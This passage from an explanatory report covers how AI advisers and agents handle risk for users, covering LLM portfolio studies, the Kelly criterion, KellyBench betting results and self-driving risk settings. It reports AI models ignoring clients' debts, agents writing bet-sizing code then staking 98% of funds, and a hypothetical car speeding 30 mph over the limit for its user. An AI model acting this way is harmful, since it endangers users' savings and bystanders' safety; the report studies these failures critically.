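For GPT-4o, income, age, debts, horizon and every other factor besides stated risk tolerance together accounted for less than 12% of the predictions about shares. The newer models relied less on stated tolerance, and GPT-5.4's allocation to cash depended most on how much money the client had readily available. Web search made every model's portfolios more diversified, but it also made the three newer models' recommendations more alike across clients.

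Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for each client, and it is hard to say how much weight stated tolerance ought to get. They describe an earlier test of 32 models by Fieberg and colleagues, who found the same reliance on stated tolerance but considered it broadly appropriate. A strict version of the deferential view would support that judgment. But investment rules also require advisers to consider capacity, and a model that barely responds to debts of $2 million isn't doing so. Clients' statements about their tolerance are also an unreliable measure of it. Conflicts between tolerance and capacity are probably rarer among real clients than in these profiles, since people with heavy debts may be less inclined to call themselves aggressive, but the clients who do have such a conflict are the ones who most need an adviser to notice it.

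The models can respond to a client's wealth in other settings. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three older models a questionnaire that the brokerage firm Charles Schwab offers investors. They asked each model to answer as an individual investor and repeated the questionnaire 100 times. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risk.

| Investor the model had to imagine | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
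|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

In Cho and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's average score more than doubled when the imagined investor was rich instead of poor. Yet in Ross and Lo's test, the same model gave financial details little weight once the client had also stated a risk tolerance. GPT-4o may use wealth to guess a client's risk tolerance and largely ignore it when the client states that tolerance directly. However, the two studies set different tasks, and Cho and colleagues tested how models answer for an imaginary investor, not what they recommend to a client.

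In the first row, the three models had no details about the client and gave different scores. If an adviser filled in missing answers this way, the risk attitude it assigned to a client who said nothing would depend on which company's model it used. FINRA's ban on guessing is meant to prevent this.

### Who is responsible for automated advice?

A firm can't avoid these duties by handing the work to software. The EU regulation expressly keeps the firm responsible for assessing suitability when it uses an automated system. Ross and Lo note that US robo-advisers, which manage portfolios automatically, have to meet the same fiduciary standard as human advisers. A broker who passes on a language model's recommendation still needs a reasonable basis for believing that it suits the customer. FINRA doesn't allow brokers to disclaim their responsibilities under the suitability rule, so a broker can't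 escape them by warning customers that the chatbot may make mistakes.

These duties are less certain to cover a general-purpose chatbot, because they apply to brokers, advisers and investment firms, and the developer may be none of these. Whether the developer counts as an adviser can depend on whether it earns money from personal recommendations about securities. Coverage also depends on the kind of answer, because FINRA's suitability rule doesn't cover general education or, under certain conditions, models that suggest how to divide money between shares and bonds, as long as they don't recommend a particular security. But a user may act on "put 90% in shares" as readily as on the name of a fund, and following that advice can do just as much damage if she needs the money next year.

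To check compliance, a firm that does have these duties can test how the advice changes with the client's details, as Ross and Lo recommend. Reading a sample of recommendations isn't enough, because each one can sound sensible by itself. The firm could submit the profile of the 63-year-old twice, once with the mortgage and once with it paid off and retirement 20 years away, with her calling herself aggressive both times. If the recommended share of stocks barely changes, the system is following her tolerance and ignoring her capacity.

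## Is avoiding ruin a sound default for an agent that manages resources?

Unlike a financial adviser, who makes recommendations for a client to decide on, an AI agent that runs a trading account or an advertising budget makes one decision after another by itself. Each loss leaves it with less to work with. Ruin means losing so much that it can't continue, and so can't take later opportunities, however good they are. Avoiding ruin therefore looks like a default that an agent could follow without knowing its principal's risk tolerance.

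The earlier argument for choosing the option with the better average over a long series depended on gains and losses adding up, as they do across 10,000 patients. When a gambler keeps reinvesting her money, gains and losses multiply instead, and the option with the best average can leave her with nothing.

### How much should a gambler stake?

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler who bets on heads either doubles her stake or loses it. Each dollar she bets earns 20 cents on average. Staking everything every time gives her the highest average wealth, which grows by 20% with each bet. After ten bets the average is 6.2 times what she started with. But she has money left only if she wins all ten, and the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The average is high because in that one case she has 1,024 times her original money.

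Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed a different aim. His gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of her wealth on each bet, so a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series she wins about 60% of the time, and her growth per bet, measured in logarithms, approaches:

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

Growth is highest where the slope of this function is zero:

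0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2

She should stake 20% of her current wealth each time, and her wealth then grows by about 2.0% a bet. If she wins with probability p and a win pays a profit of b dollars per dollar staked, the same steps give f = (bp − (1 − p))/b. Gamblers and investors call this rule the Kelly criterion. She shouldn't bet if the formula gives zero or less. The table shows what different stakes do to $1,000.

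| Stake | Long-run growth per bet | Average wealth after 100 bets | Median wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $7,245 | $4,500 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $50,500 | $7,490 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $2.2 million | $783 |
| 100% | Ruin | $82.8 billion | $0 |

Staking 40% instead of 20% makes average wealth more than 40 times as large, but the typical gambler now slowly loses money. A win and a loss multiply her wealth by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and she doesn't win often enough to make up for it. She loses money in the long run at any stake above about 39%. Staking 10% instead of 20% reduces her growth rate by only a quarter.

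### What the proofs establish

Kelly proved that a gambler who bets the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of one who bets any other fixed fraction, and then stay ahead. In 1961, Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* extended the result to rivals who change their stakes from bet to bet. It also showed that, in the limit as the target wealth grows, no other strategy reaches the target in fewer bets on average.

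Kelly's gambler can take a long time to pull ahead. With the 60% coin, a gambler who stakes 10% has about a 30% chance of being ahead of Kelly's gambler after 100 bets, and about a 6% chance after 1,000. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. He set this aside by assuming that the game never ends.

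### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson disagreed with Kelly's admirers. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson 2011), a reprint of a 1971 article, he agrees that Kelly's gambler almost certainly ends up richer over a long series of bets, but denies that everyone should therefore bet as she does. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson 2011), he accepts that such a gambler will probably beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

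The Kelly stake of 20% maximizes expected utility for a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth. A more cautious gambler, whose utility is −1/x when her wealth is x, should stake about 10% on the same coin. A more daring one, with a utility of √x, should stake about 38%, although her wealth will then typically grow by only 0.1% a bet. After each bet, these two gamblers face the same choice with more or less money, so their stakes are right for them whether they bet once or 10,000 times.

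The two gamblers' bets don't converge, even though both know that about 60% of the flips will be heads. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025) explain why in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (this Samuelson is Larry, not Paul). Over a long series, an unusual share of wins is extremely unlikely, but it changes final wealth so much that it can still dominate expected utility. The cautious gambler bets as a Kelly gambler would if the coin landed heads 55% of the time, and the daring one bets as a Kelly gambler would if it landed heads 69% of the time.

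Eden and colleagues don't say whether people ought to care so much about remote possibilities. A proxy who thinks they shouldn't has a reason to use Kelly's rule, but acting on that reason means overriding the principal's risk attitude. On the deferential view, the rule suits only principals whose utility is logarithmic or close to it.

### Why stake only a fraction of Kelly?

Even people who accept Kelly's rule often stake less than the full Kelly amount. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends the rule but calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct. In a simulation he describes, an investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. The table compares betting the full Kelly stake with betting half of it, over 1,000 repetitions.

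| Result after 700 bets | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Final wealth above $500 | 91.6% | 99.0% |
| Final wealth above $1,000 | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Final wealth above $100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

An investor who follows the full rule never stakes everything, so in theory she never reaches zero. But she can still lose 98% of her money even if every bet is favorable, which for most people would be ruin in practice. Smaller stakes make large losses much rarer. With the 60% coin, a gambler who stakes 20% has a 40–50% chance of falling to half her starting money at some point. If she stakes 10%, the chance is 9–12%.

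Errors in the estimated odds are another reason to stake less. Suppose the gambler believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. If she bets 20% as she intended, her growth falls to almost zero. The correct stake is 10%, which in this example happens to be half of what she intended.

Uncertainty about the odds doesn't by itself justify a smaller stake. If the true chance of winning an even-money bet is equally likely to be 55% or 65%, a 20% stake still gives the highest expected growth, because the growth formula depends only on the average probability. But errors are rarely so balanced. A gambler bets when her estimate is more optimistic than the market's, so she disproportionately picks bets she has overestimated. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bill Benter dealt with this problem in Hong Kong horse racing by combining his own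 probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, and then betting only a fraction of the Kelly stake.

### Can growth rates replace risk preferences?

Some researchers think the mathematics of growth can settle how cautious to be without reference to anyone's tastes. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters argues that economists have wrongly assumed ergodicity, which means that a process's average over many possible histories equals its average over time in one history. The two averages differ for the gambler who stakes everything. Average wealth across all possible gamblers grows by 20% a bet, but any one of them who keeps playing goes broke. Peters argues that a person should care about growth over time because she lives through only one history.

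If an agent should maximize the growth rate of its wealth, the right risk attitude depends on how that wealth changes. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) treats growth-rate maximization as expected utility theory with the utility function already chosen. Utility is logarithmic if gains and losses multiply wealth, and equal to the amount of money if they add to it. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) presents risk aversion as optimal behavior given how wealth changes and how much the agent has, not as a psychological trait.

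Using growth rates to set an agent's risk attitude would be convenient for developers. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) argues that the approach especially suits machines because it doesn't rely on psychology, which machines lack. But an agent that manages someone's savings acts for a principal who does have a psychology. In Thoma's terms, using growth rates regardless of the principal's preferences is a required view, and it needs the same defense as any other.

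Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory assumes nothing about averages over time, because it applies equally to a choice that someone makes once. They also give a counterexample. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds of one of two processes:

- Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 in every round, so she is certain to end up with less than a cent.
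- Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 in each round with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise reduces it to practically nothing by multiplying it by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

B gives her a better than 99.9% chance of $10 million, and almost everyone would choose it. Yet A has the higher growth rate. In powers of ten, A's rate is −3 per round, while B's is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19.

Peters could answer that growth rates are meant for long series. After enough rounds, the disaster in B will almost certainly happen, and B will then leave her with even less than A. But someone still has to decide whether three rounds, or thirty years of saving, is long enough for the growth rate to matter. Doctor and colleagues add that people need money along the way, for instance while they raise children, and that growth rates have no meaning for outcomes that aren't quantities.

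The evidence about behavior doesn't resolve the dispute. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that participants chose as if they had roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their money, and roughly linear utility when gambles added or subtracted money. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version, object that researchers shouldn't analyze each choice as if it paid out separately, because participants received only a final payment based on ten of the 312 rounds in each part. Multiplied outcomes are also harder to calculate, which can make people cautious. Even if the finding holds, people who respond to the type of gamble may still differ in how cautious they are.

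A concern for the long run doesn't single out Kelly's stake either. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides average logarithmic growth by its standard deviation. For the same 60% coin, the best stake by this measure is zero.

### How people and language models manage a budget

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, $25 each and 30 minutes to bet on a simulation of this coin. Participants knew it had a 60% chance of landing heads. They could keep their final balance up to $250, but they learned of this limit only when a bet could take them to it.

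Only 21% of participants reached the maximum, defined as finishing with at least $200, and 28% went bust, finishing with less than $2. In simulations, players who always staked 10%, 15% or 20% of their money reached $250 about 95% of the time, while those who always staked 5% or 40% did so about 70% of the time. Participants staked 15% on average, but they varied their bets erratically, and 18 of them staked everything on a single flip. Two-thirds bet on tails at least once, which no risk attitude explains, since tails paid the same odds as heads. A taste for more risk than Kelly betting involves is therefore unlikely to be the main reason most participants fell short.

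Grady and colleagues gave language models a harder task. Each agent bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, about 120 matchdays, at real bookmakers' odds. It had decades of match data and could write code to predict results. The researchers told it to maximize the long-term growth of its money, and it had to bet at least a penny every matchday. Five models played the season five times each, from a starting balance that the researchers scaled to £100,000.

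| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost everything. The main cause was that, on the bets they placed, all five models' probabilities were less accurate than those implied by the odds. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made profit even harder. The Kelly stake is zero for a bettor with no advantage over the market, so the best an agent could do was bet pennies. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage and bet pennies for the rest of the season.

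Poor bet sizing made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed Kelly's rule, but in nine runs the agent used no principled method to size its bets, and in seven it wrote code for the rule and never ran it. One Kimi K2.5 agent wrote a correct function for betting a quarter of the amount Kelly's rule recommends, never used it, and then accidentally bet about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton. Runs that kept updating their predictions lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs that never did.

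These results come from one season, so luck had a large effect, and the models were current in early 2026. Because the instructions set the goal, the losses are evidence about the models' forecasting and discipline, but little evidence about what risks they would choose for a user.

Limiting the size of each bet may not help much. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) compared models that had to bet a fixed amount with models that could choose any amount up to the same maximum. In 2,400 games with three models and maximum bets of $10 to $70, models that could choose went bankrupt more often in 14 of 24 comparisons, less often in two and equally often in eight, even though their average bet was smaller than the fixed amount. This is partly because two of the models often declined to play when the fixed bet was large. But the third played nearly every game under both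 rules and still tended to go bankrupt more often when it could choose.

### When can a proxy use Kelly's rule?

Kelly said his theory requires that the gambler be able to reinvest her profits and vary how much she bets. He imagined a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This man should choose the bet with the highest average return, because a loss this week doesn't reduce what he can bet next week. An agent with a fixed monthly advertising budget is in much the same position if unspent money doesn't carry over and sales revenue goes elsewhere. Kelly staking would make it hold back money with no benefit.

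There must also be many bets, and the agent must know the odds or be able to estimate them well. KellyBench suggests that the last condition is the hardest to meet. An agent that overestimates its advantage will calculate too large a stake and may consider it prudent.

Medical choices fail most of these conditions. The patient choosing between Thoma's treatments can't take a fifth of a treatment or reinvest the years she gains. Suppose she would otherwise live another 20 years, and her proxy applies logarithmic utility anyway. Treatment 1 leaves her 18 years. Treatment 2 leaves her either 20 years or 2, with an average of 18.2, but logarithmic utility treats it as equivalent to a certain 15.9 years. The proxy would choose treatment 1 even if the patient were risk-neutral and valued every year equally.

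Someone who needs money by a fixed date may have to take larger risks than Kelly betting allows. Suppose a woman has $1,000, must repay $2,000 after three flips of the 60% coin, and will lose her home if she falls short. With Kelly stakes she can't succeed, because even three wins would give her only $1,728. Breiman worked out how to maximize the chance of reaching a target in a fixed number of bets. One such strategy here is to stake $500 first. If she wins, she stakes another $500, and if that bet loses, she stakes her remaining $1,000. If she loses the first bet, she stakes everything on each of the next two. This gives her a 64.8% chance of keeping her home, but if she fails, she also loses all her money.

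Even when Kelly's conditions hold, the agent has to know what counts as the principal's wealth. Suppose a user with $200,000 gives an agent $1,000. A 20% stake is $200 if her wealth means the account, but $40,000 if it means everything she owns. If she would refill the account after a loss, emptying it isn't ruin, and the agent could stake all $1,000 on one favorable flip. If she wouldn't, losing everything would prevent the agent from making more favorable bets, so it should base its stakes on the account. Future earnings matter too. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* points out that most of young people's wealth is their ability to earn, which is a reason for them to put more of their savings in shares than people near retirement.

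For an account that does compound, the Kelly stake is more useful as a maximum than as a target. Staking more lowers long-run growth and increases the risk of large losses, so it appeals only to principals who care a great deal about a small chance of a very large gain. Haghani and Dewey note that logarithmic utility implies more tolerance for risk than most people show. An agent that doesn't know its principal's attitude should therefore stake well below the maximum. Under Buchak's cautious default, the agent would refuse a single bet on the coin at any stake, but it could accept a long series of bets if it evaluated them as a whole.

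### A floor on losses

A floor is an amount that the agent must not risk. Suppose it manages $10,000 for a user who needs $6,000 of it for rent. If it stakes 20% of the whole account on each flip and loses the first three, she has $5,120 left and can't pay her rent. If it sets aside the $6,000 and stakes 20% of the rest on each flip, starting with $800, she can still pay her rent however many flips it loses.

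The floor doesn't determine how much of the $4,000 to risk. Of two users who both need $6,000 for rent, one might want the agent to bet $100 at a time and the other might want it to bet all $4,000. The floor reflects their risk capacity, which trustees also have to consider, and the stakes above it reflect their risk tolerance. Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* describes someone at the bare minimum of subsistence who might refuse any option that could involve a loss, however many favorable bets come with it. She might gamble freely if she had money to spare, and an agent that had inferred a general dislike of risk from her refusals would then be too cautious.

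A floor also needs less information than Kelly's rule. It works for a single decision as well as a series, and it holds even if the agent's probabilities are wrong, as long as the agent can't lose more than it stakes. Borrowing breaks that condition, and Ziemba warns that an investor who bets with borrowed money can lose much more than she started with. The Kimi agent's unused function is a reason not to rely on the agent's own code to enforce the floor. The user or developer can instead keep the protected money in an account the agent can't access.

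The right floor still depends on what the principal needs. If an agent protected the $1,000 held by the woman who owes $2,000, it would avoid ruin in the gambler's sense but guarantee that she lost her home.

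## Whose risk attitude should an AI agent carry: the user's, the developer's or the public's?

A floor protects one user's account, but the company that builds the agent decides how it behaves in every user's account at once. A gamble that looks bad to one user can look excellent to the company.

### One gamble or a thousand

Suppose an agent can take a gamble for its user with an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $100. The average gain is $50. A cautious user with the risk function r(p) = p² values the gamble at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, so she would want the agent to refuse it. Now suppose the agent takes the gamble once for each of 1,000 such users, with independent results. The total gain averages $50,000. Each result has a standard deviation of $150, so the total has one of 150 × √1,000, or about $4,700. The users would lose money as a group only if the total fell more than ten standard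 deviations below its average, which in practice never happens.

But no user receives the total. About 500 of them lose $100 each, and all 1,000 faced a gamble they find as bad as a certain $25 loss. Large numbers would help them only if somebody pooled the money. If the developer did this and paid everyone an equal share, each user would get about $50, which even very cautious users would accept.

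A user who takes many gambles herself is in a better position because she receives their combined result, like the saver who keeps her money in a volatile fund for 30 years. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that if agents let people take far more of these gambles than before, refusing each one will make less sense, and cautious people may fall behind.

The developer's near-certain total also depends on independence. Copies of an agent share the same code and training, so one mistake can affect thousands of accounts on the same day. If ρ is the correlation between any two users' results, the standard deviation of the total for n users is:

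σ = 150 × √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Correlation between users' results | Average total for 1,000 users | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $4,700 |
| 0.01 | $50,000 | $15,700 |
| 0.1 | $50,000 | $47,600 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

If the correlation between the gambles is only 0.1, the standard deviation is almost as large as the average gain. If it is 1, the thousand gambles amount to one gamble with an even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000, which a developer could reasonably refuse. When high-frequency trading programs dominated financial markets, there were already flash crashes, or sudden collapses in prices.

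### The moral proxy problem

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whom an artificial agent acts for, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent could stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as the driver of a car, or for people who control many agents at once, such as designers and regulators.

In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches a man stumbling at the side of the road. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing him, and changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. The car's passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if the car stays and 0.002 if it changes lanes, but Thoma thinks many people would stay, even after reflection, to rule out killing two. She finds this neither irrational nor immoral. A developer, however, makes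 the same choice for a whole fleet. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying would kill about 300 people. Changing lanes would kill about 200, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

The example requires an unusual kind of caution. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² would change lanes, because she gives both small chances about twice their normal weight, so the comparison between them stays the same. To stay in the lane out of caution alone, someone would have to give a 0.1% chance of disaster more than half the weight of a 0.3% chance. Some people who would stay may be unwilling to steer into danger because of their views about causing harm rather than their attitude to risk.

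In Thoma's other example, a rescue center can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three people or nobody. A cautious dispatcher with r(p) = p² values the gamble at 0.75 lives and so chooses the certain rescue. If the center faced this choice 100 times, always gambling would save 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

Regulators therefore face a dilemma. If cars stand in for their users, developers have to make room for caution. They could let each user set the level of caution, copy what most people would do or, if they don't know users' attitudes, apply Buchak's cautious default. More people will then almost certainly die in cases like these than if every car were risk-neutral. If cars stand in for designers or regulators, each car should be risk-neutral. It will then sometimes do things its owner would have rejected after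 careful thought, and companies or governments will control decisions that millions of drivers used to make separately. As Thoma notes, developers usually design agents to maximize the expected value of some objective, which amounts to choosing risk neutrality without arguing for it.

She gives reasons on both sides. The owner decides to use the car, may witness the accident and has to live with the memory, so feeling responsible for a choice they would never have made is a burden. Reasonable people also disagree about risk, which gives companies and governments a reason to stay neutral and let individuals decide. On the other side, designers face the combined choice and would have to ignore its consequences to build cautious cars. Luck also largely determines which car meets a stumbling pedestrian, so it seems unfair to hold that one owner responsible. Sharing the responsibility doesn't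 remove the problem, because the owner and the designer would each have to answer for choices that make sense only from the other's position.

In some cases users would agree to a common setting. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whose argument Thoma describes, warn that if owners can choose how selfishly their cars behave, everyone may choose a selfish setting and end up worse off than under a compulsory altruistic one. In the lane change, no car's odds depend on how other owners set their cars, so this reason for a common setting doesn't apply.

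The dilemma is less severe if the people in danger count as principals too. Suppose 10 million people are all equally likely to be the man at the roadside or a passenger in the other car. Each has a 30 in a million chance of dying in these 100,000 encounters if the fleet stays in lane, and a 20 in a million chance if it changes lanes. Anyone who cares only about her own survival prefers the lower chance, however cautious she is, so the risk-neutral fleet is better by ex ante Pareto. The argument fails if some people always walk and others always drive, because changing lanes then moves the danger from one group to the other. It also fails for the $200 gamble, which cautious users have their own reasons to refuse. Risk neutrality is therefore easier to defend for dangers that the public shares evenly than for a user's own money.

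### Representatives and tools

In *How Should Artificial Agents Make Risky Choices on Our Behalf?* (2021), Thoma suggests that whose risk attitude an agent should use may depend on the context. Clatterbuck and colleagues help explain why by describing two models of an agent. A representative acts in the user's name, as a lawyer does, and should decide as the user would, which requires copying her risk attitude. A ready-made tool is meant to produce good results, and its developer sets the risk attitude and publishes the tool's track record so that users know what to expect.

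A developer has several options between copying the user's risk attitude completely and using one fixed attitude for everyone. It can copy the user's attitude within limits, start from a default that adjusts partly to her, or use the attitude typical of people like her. It can also offer a menu of fixed attitudes, or make the agent more cautious when the stakes are higher.

A booking assistant usually affects only its user, who can easily correct it. It should copy her risk attitude when it writes to other people in her name. If it gambles on getting a table and leaves her guests standing outside, they will think she took the chance. For flights, an assistant with a preset risk attitude may work just as well as one that copies hers. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers test travel assistants with different risk attitudes and publish how many flights their users miss and how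 long they wait at airports. A traveler may not be able to describe her risk attitude, but she can probably choose between waiting two and a half hours each time and missing one flight in 200, or waiting an hour and missing one in 40.

More is at stake with an investment agent, and its user's attitude is harder to copy. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes a new kind of misalignment between people and agents, which can arise even if the agent has no preferences of its own, because people can't fully put their preferences into words. Clear instructions don't always work either. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), researchers told stock-picking agents built on language models which risk attitude to adopt. An agent recommended selling a volatile share when told to be risk-averse and buying it when told to be risk-neutral. But they left the risk-seeking instruction out of their final evaluation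 because it produced almost the same answers as the risk-neutral one. A risk-seeking client who used such an agent would therefore get roughly risk-neutral advice without knowing it.

A menu makes the differences visible. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one from Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014:

| Portfolio | Shares | Growth of $10,000 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
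| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

None of the three options will suit every client exactly, but each client can see roughly what she is accepting. The menu also excludes portfolios made up entirely of shares or entirely of bonds. Her choice doesn't show whether she can afford a 44% loss, so the agent also has to check her risk capacity.

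A power-grid controller makes decisions for millions of people who never chose it. Suppose keeping a spare plant running costs $2 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a blackout that would cost the region $150 million. A risk-neutral controller shuts the plant, because the expected loss from a blackout is only $1.5 million a year. A risk-averse controller with r(p) = p² keeps it running, because it treats the risk as equivalent to a certain loss of 150 × (1 − 0.99²), or about $3 million.

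The grid controller should be a tool, but a public body should set its risk attitude. The utility that buys the software shouldn't choose that attitude by its own taste, because residents bear most of the harm. The developer can't count on losses averaging out, because a blackout hits a whole region at once and one bug could cause several grids that run the software to fail. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like. Voters have no comparable power over a company whose software makes such decisions.

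### Risks to people who never agreed

A user can accept a risk to her own savings, but she can't accept one on a pedestrian's behalf. In October 2025, according to Electrek, Tesla added a mode called Mad Max to its driver-assistance system, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing Hurry mode. A week earlier, it had introduced a slower mode called Sloth. The driver's choice of mode affects pedestrians as well as the driver.

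Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters that some drivers said on social media that cars in Tesla's Mad Max mode could exceed the speed limit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information and said the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving. The agency was already reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations involving the wider system, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but these don't show how dangerous the new mode is. In *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025), the OECD's incident monitor classed the mode as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to injuries, but recorded no new incident.

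Even if the driver is legally responsible for what the car does, Tesla is responsible for offering the setting. The setting saves time for a driver who is running late but increases the danger to people outside the car. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Ordinary driving may pass this test, because pedestrians also rely on buses, deliveries and ambulances, but it is hard to see how they benefit from a mode for drivers who are late.

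In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supports the allegation with three links to videos, and the agency hasn't decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, Tesla can't defend the speed as its passengers' choice, because they don't drive the car.

Developers owe a duty of care to their users and other people their products affect. Clatterbuck and colleagues take the idea from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case behind much of modern negligence law. It requires people to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to anyone so closely affected by their actions that they ought to have that person in mind. A developer is negligent if it fails to find out what risks its agent takes, and reckless if it knows about an unreasonable risk and does too little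 about it. To meet its duty, it should test the agent with different risk settings before release, over short and long periods, and publish the results.

The tests have to measure both how well the agent suits its user and how much it harms other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a user who is extremely cautious about being late. Her car calculates that driving 30 miles per hour over the limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time. The car has correctly copied her caution about lateness, but it endangers everyone else on the road.

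### What range of settings should developers permit?

If caution about one thing can cause recklessness about another, a rule that only excludes "risk-seeking" settings will miss dangerous ones. A better rule would limit how much danger a setting creates for others. The table gives invented figures for a fleet of 100,000 cars that each travel 10,000 miles a year.

| Driving profile | Miles per injury to someone outside the car | One car's yearly chance of injuring someone | Injuries per year across the fleet |
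|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 2.5 million | 0.4% | 400 |
| Standard | 2 million | 0.5% | 500 |
| Fast | 1 million | 1% | 1,000 |

An owner who switches from standard to fast adds half a percentage point to her yearly chance of injuring someone, which may seem negligible to her. If every owner switches, another 500 people get hurt each year. A regulator could require at least 1.8 million miles per injury, which would rule out the fast profile and leave owners free to choose between the other two. The permitted range also needs a lower limit on speed, since a car that drives much slower than surrounding traffic can be dangerous.

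Within these limits, users can differ about risks that fall mainly on them. One might leave early for every appointment, while another takes a route that is usually quicker but sometimes jams. The exact limits will be partly arbitrary. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that driving 30 miles per hour over the speed limit is reckless but ask whether 15 is, and they offer no general formula.

### Should developers limit users' own risks?

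Limits on an agent's risk-taking are harder to justify when only the user can lose. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether it would be responsible to offer a financial agent that puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. They think developers might have paternalistic reasons to refuse, but acknowledge that this is controversial.

One objection is that the user is spending her own money and could legally buy the lottery tickets herself. Thoma points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs to make. So a speed cap that protects pedestrians isn't paternalistic, unlike a ban on lottery tickets.

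Another objection is that developers' limits can work much like a ban that no legislature has voted for. A client whose adviser refuses to help can find another adviser, but users can't easily do the same if a few companies supply most agents and all set the same limit. The companies may also have set that limit to avoid blame.

Users may be reluctant to hand over their decisions to an AI even when doing so would get them better results. The experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026) gave participants in a negotiation three kinds of AI help. Welfare was highest when an AI delegate acted for them, but when the researchers asked which kind they would want next time, 107 chose an adviser, 47 the delegate and 37 a coach. Many who preferred the adviser credited its performance, so this isn't clear evidence that people value control for its own sake.

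A developer can protect users without overruling them. The agent could refuse by default to risk money its user needs for rent, and let her lift the limit after she has seen how often similar bets lost everything. She could then risk that money only by deciding to, and a misunderstood instruction couldn't empty her account. Some users would still ruin themselves, as they can now without an agent.

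A firm limit is easier to justify when private gambles add up to a public risk. If 100,000 agents put their users' savings into the same small cryptocurrency, they can drive up the price and then crash it when they all sell. Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry that large numbers of risk-seeking agents could force cautious people to take more risk to participate in a market. They compare this to traffic in Chicago, which sometimes moves at 20 miles per hour over the speed limit, so careful drivers have to speed to keep up. A limit on the agents' combined purchases of one asset would protect those people and still leave each user free to gamble with her own money elsewhere.

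## What risk attitudes do current AI models bring to choices for users?

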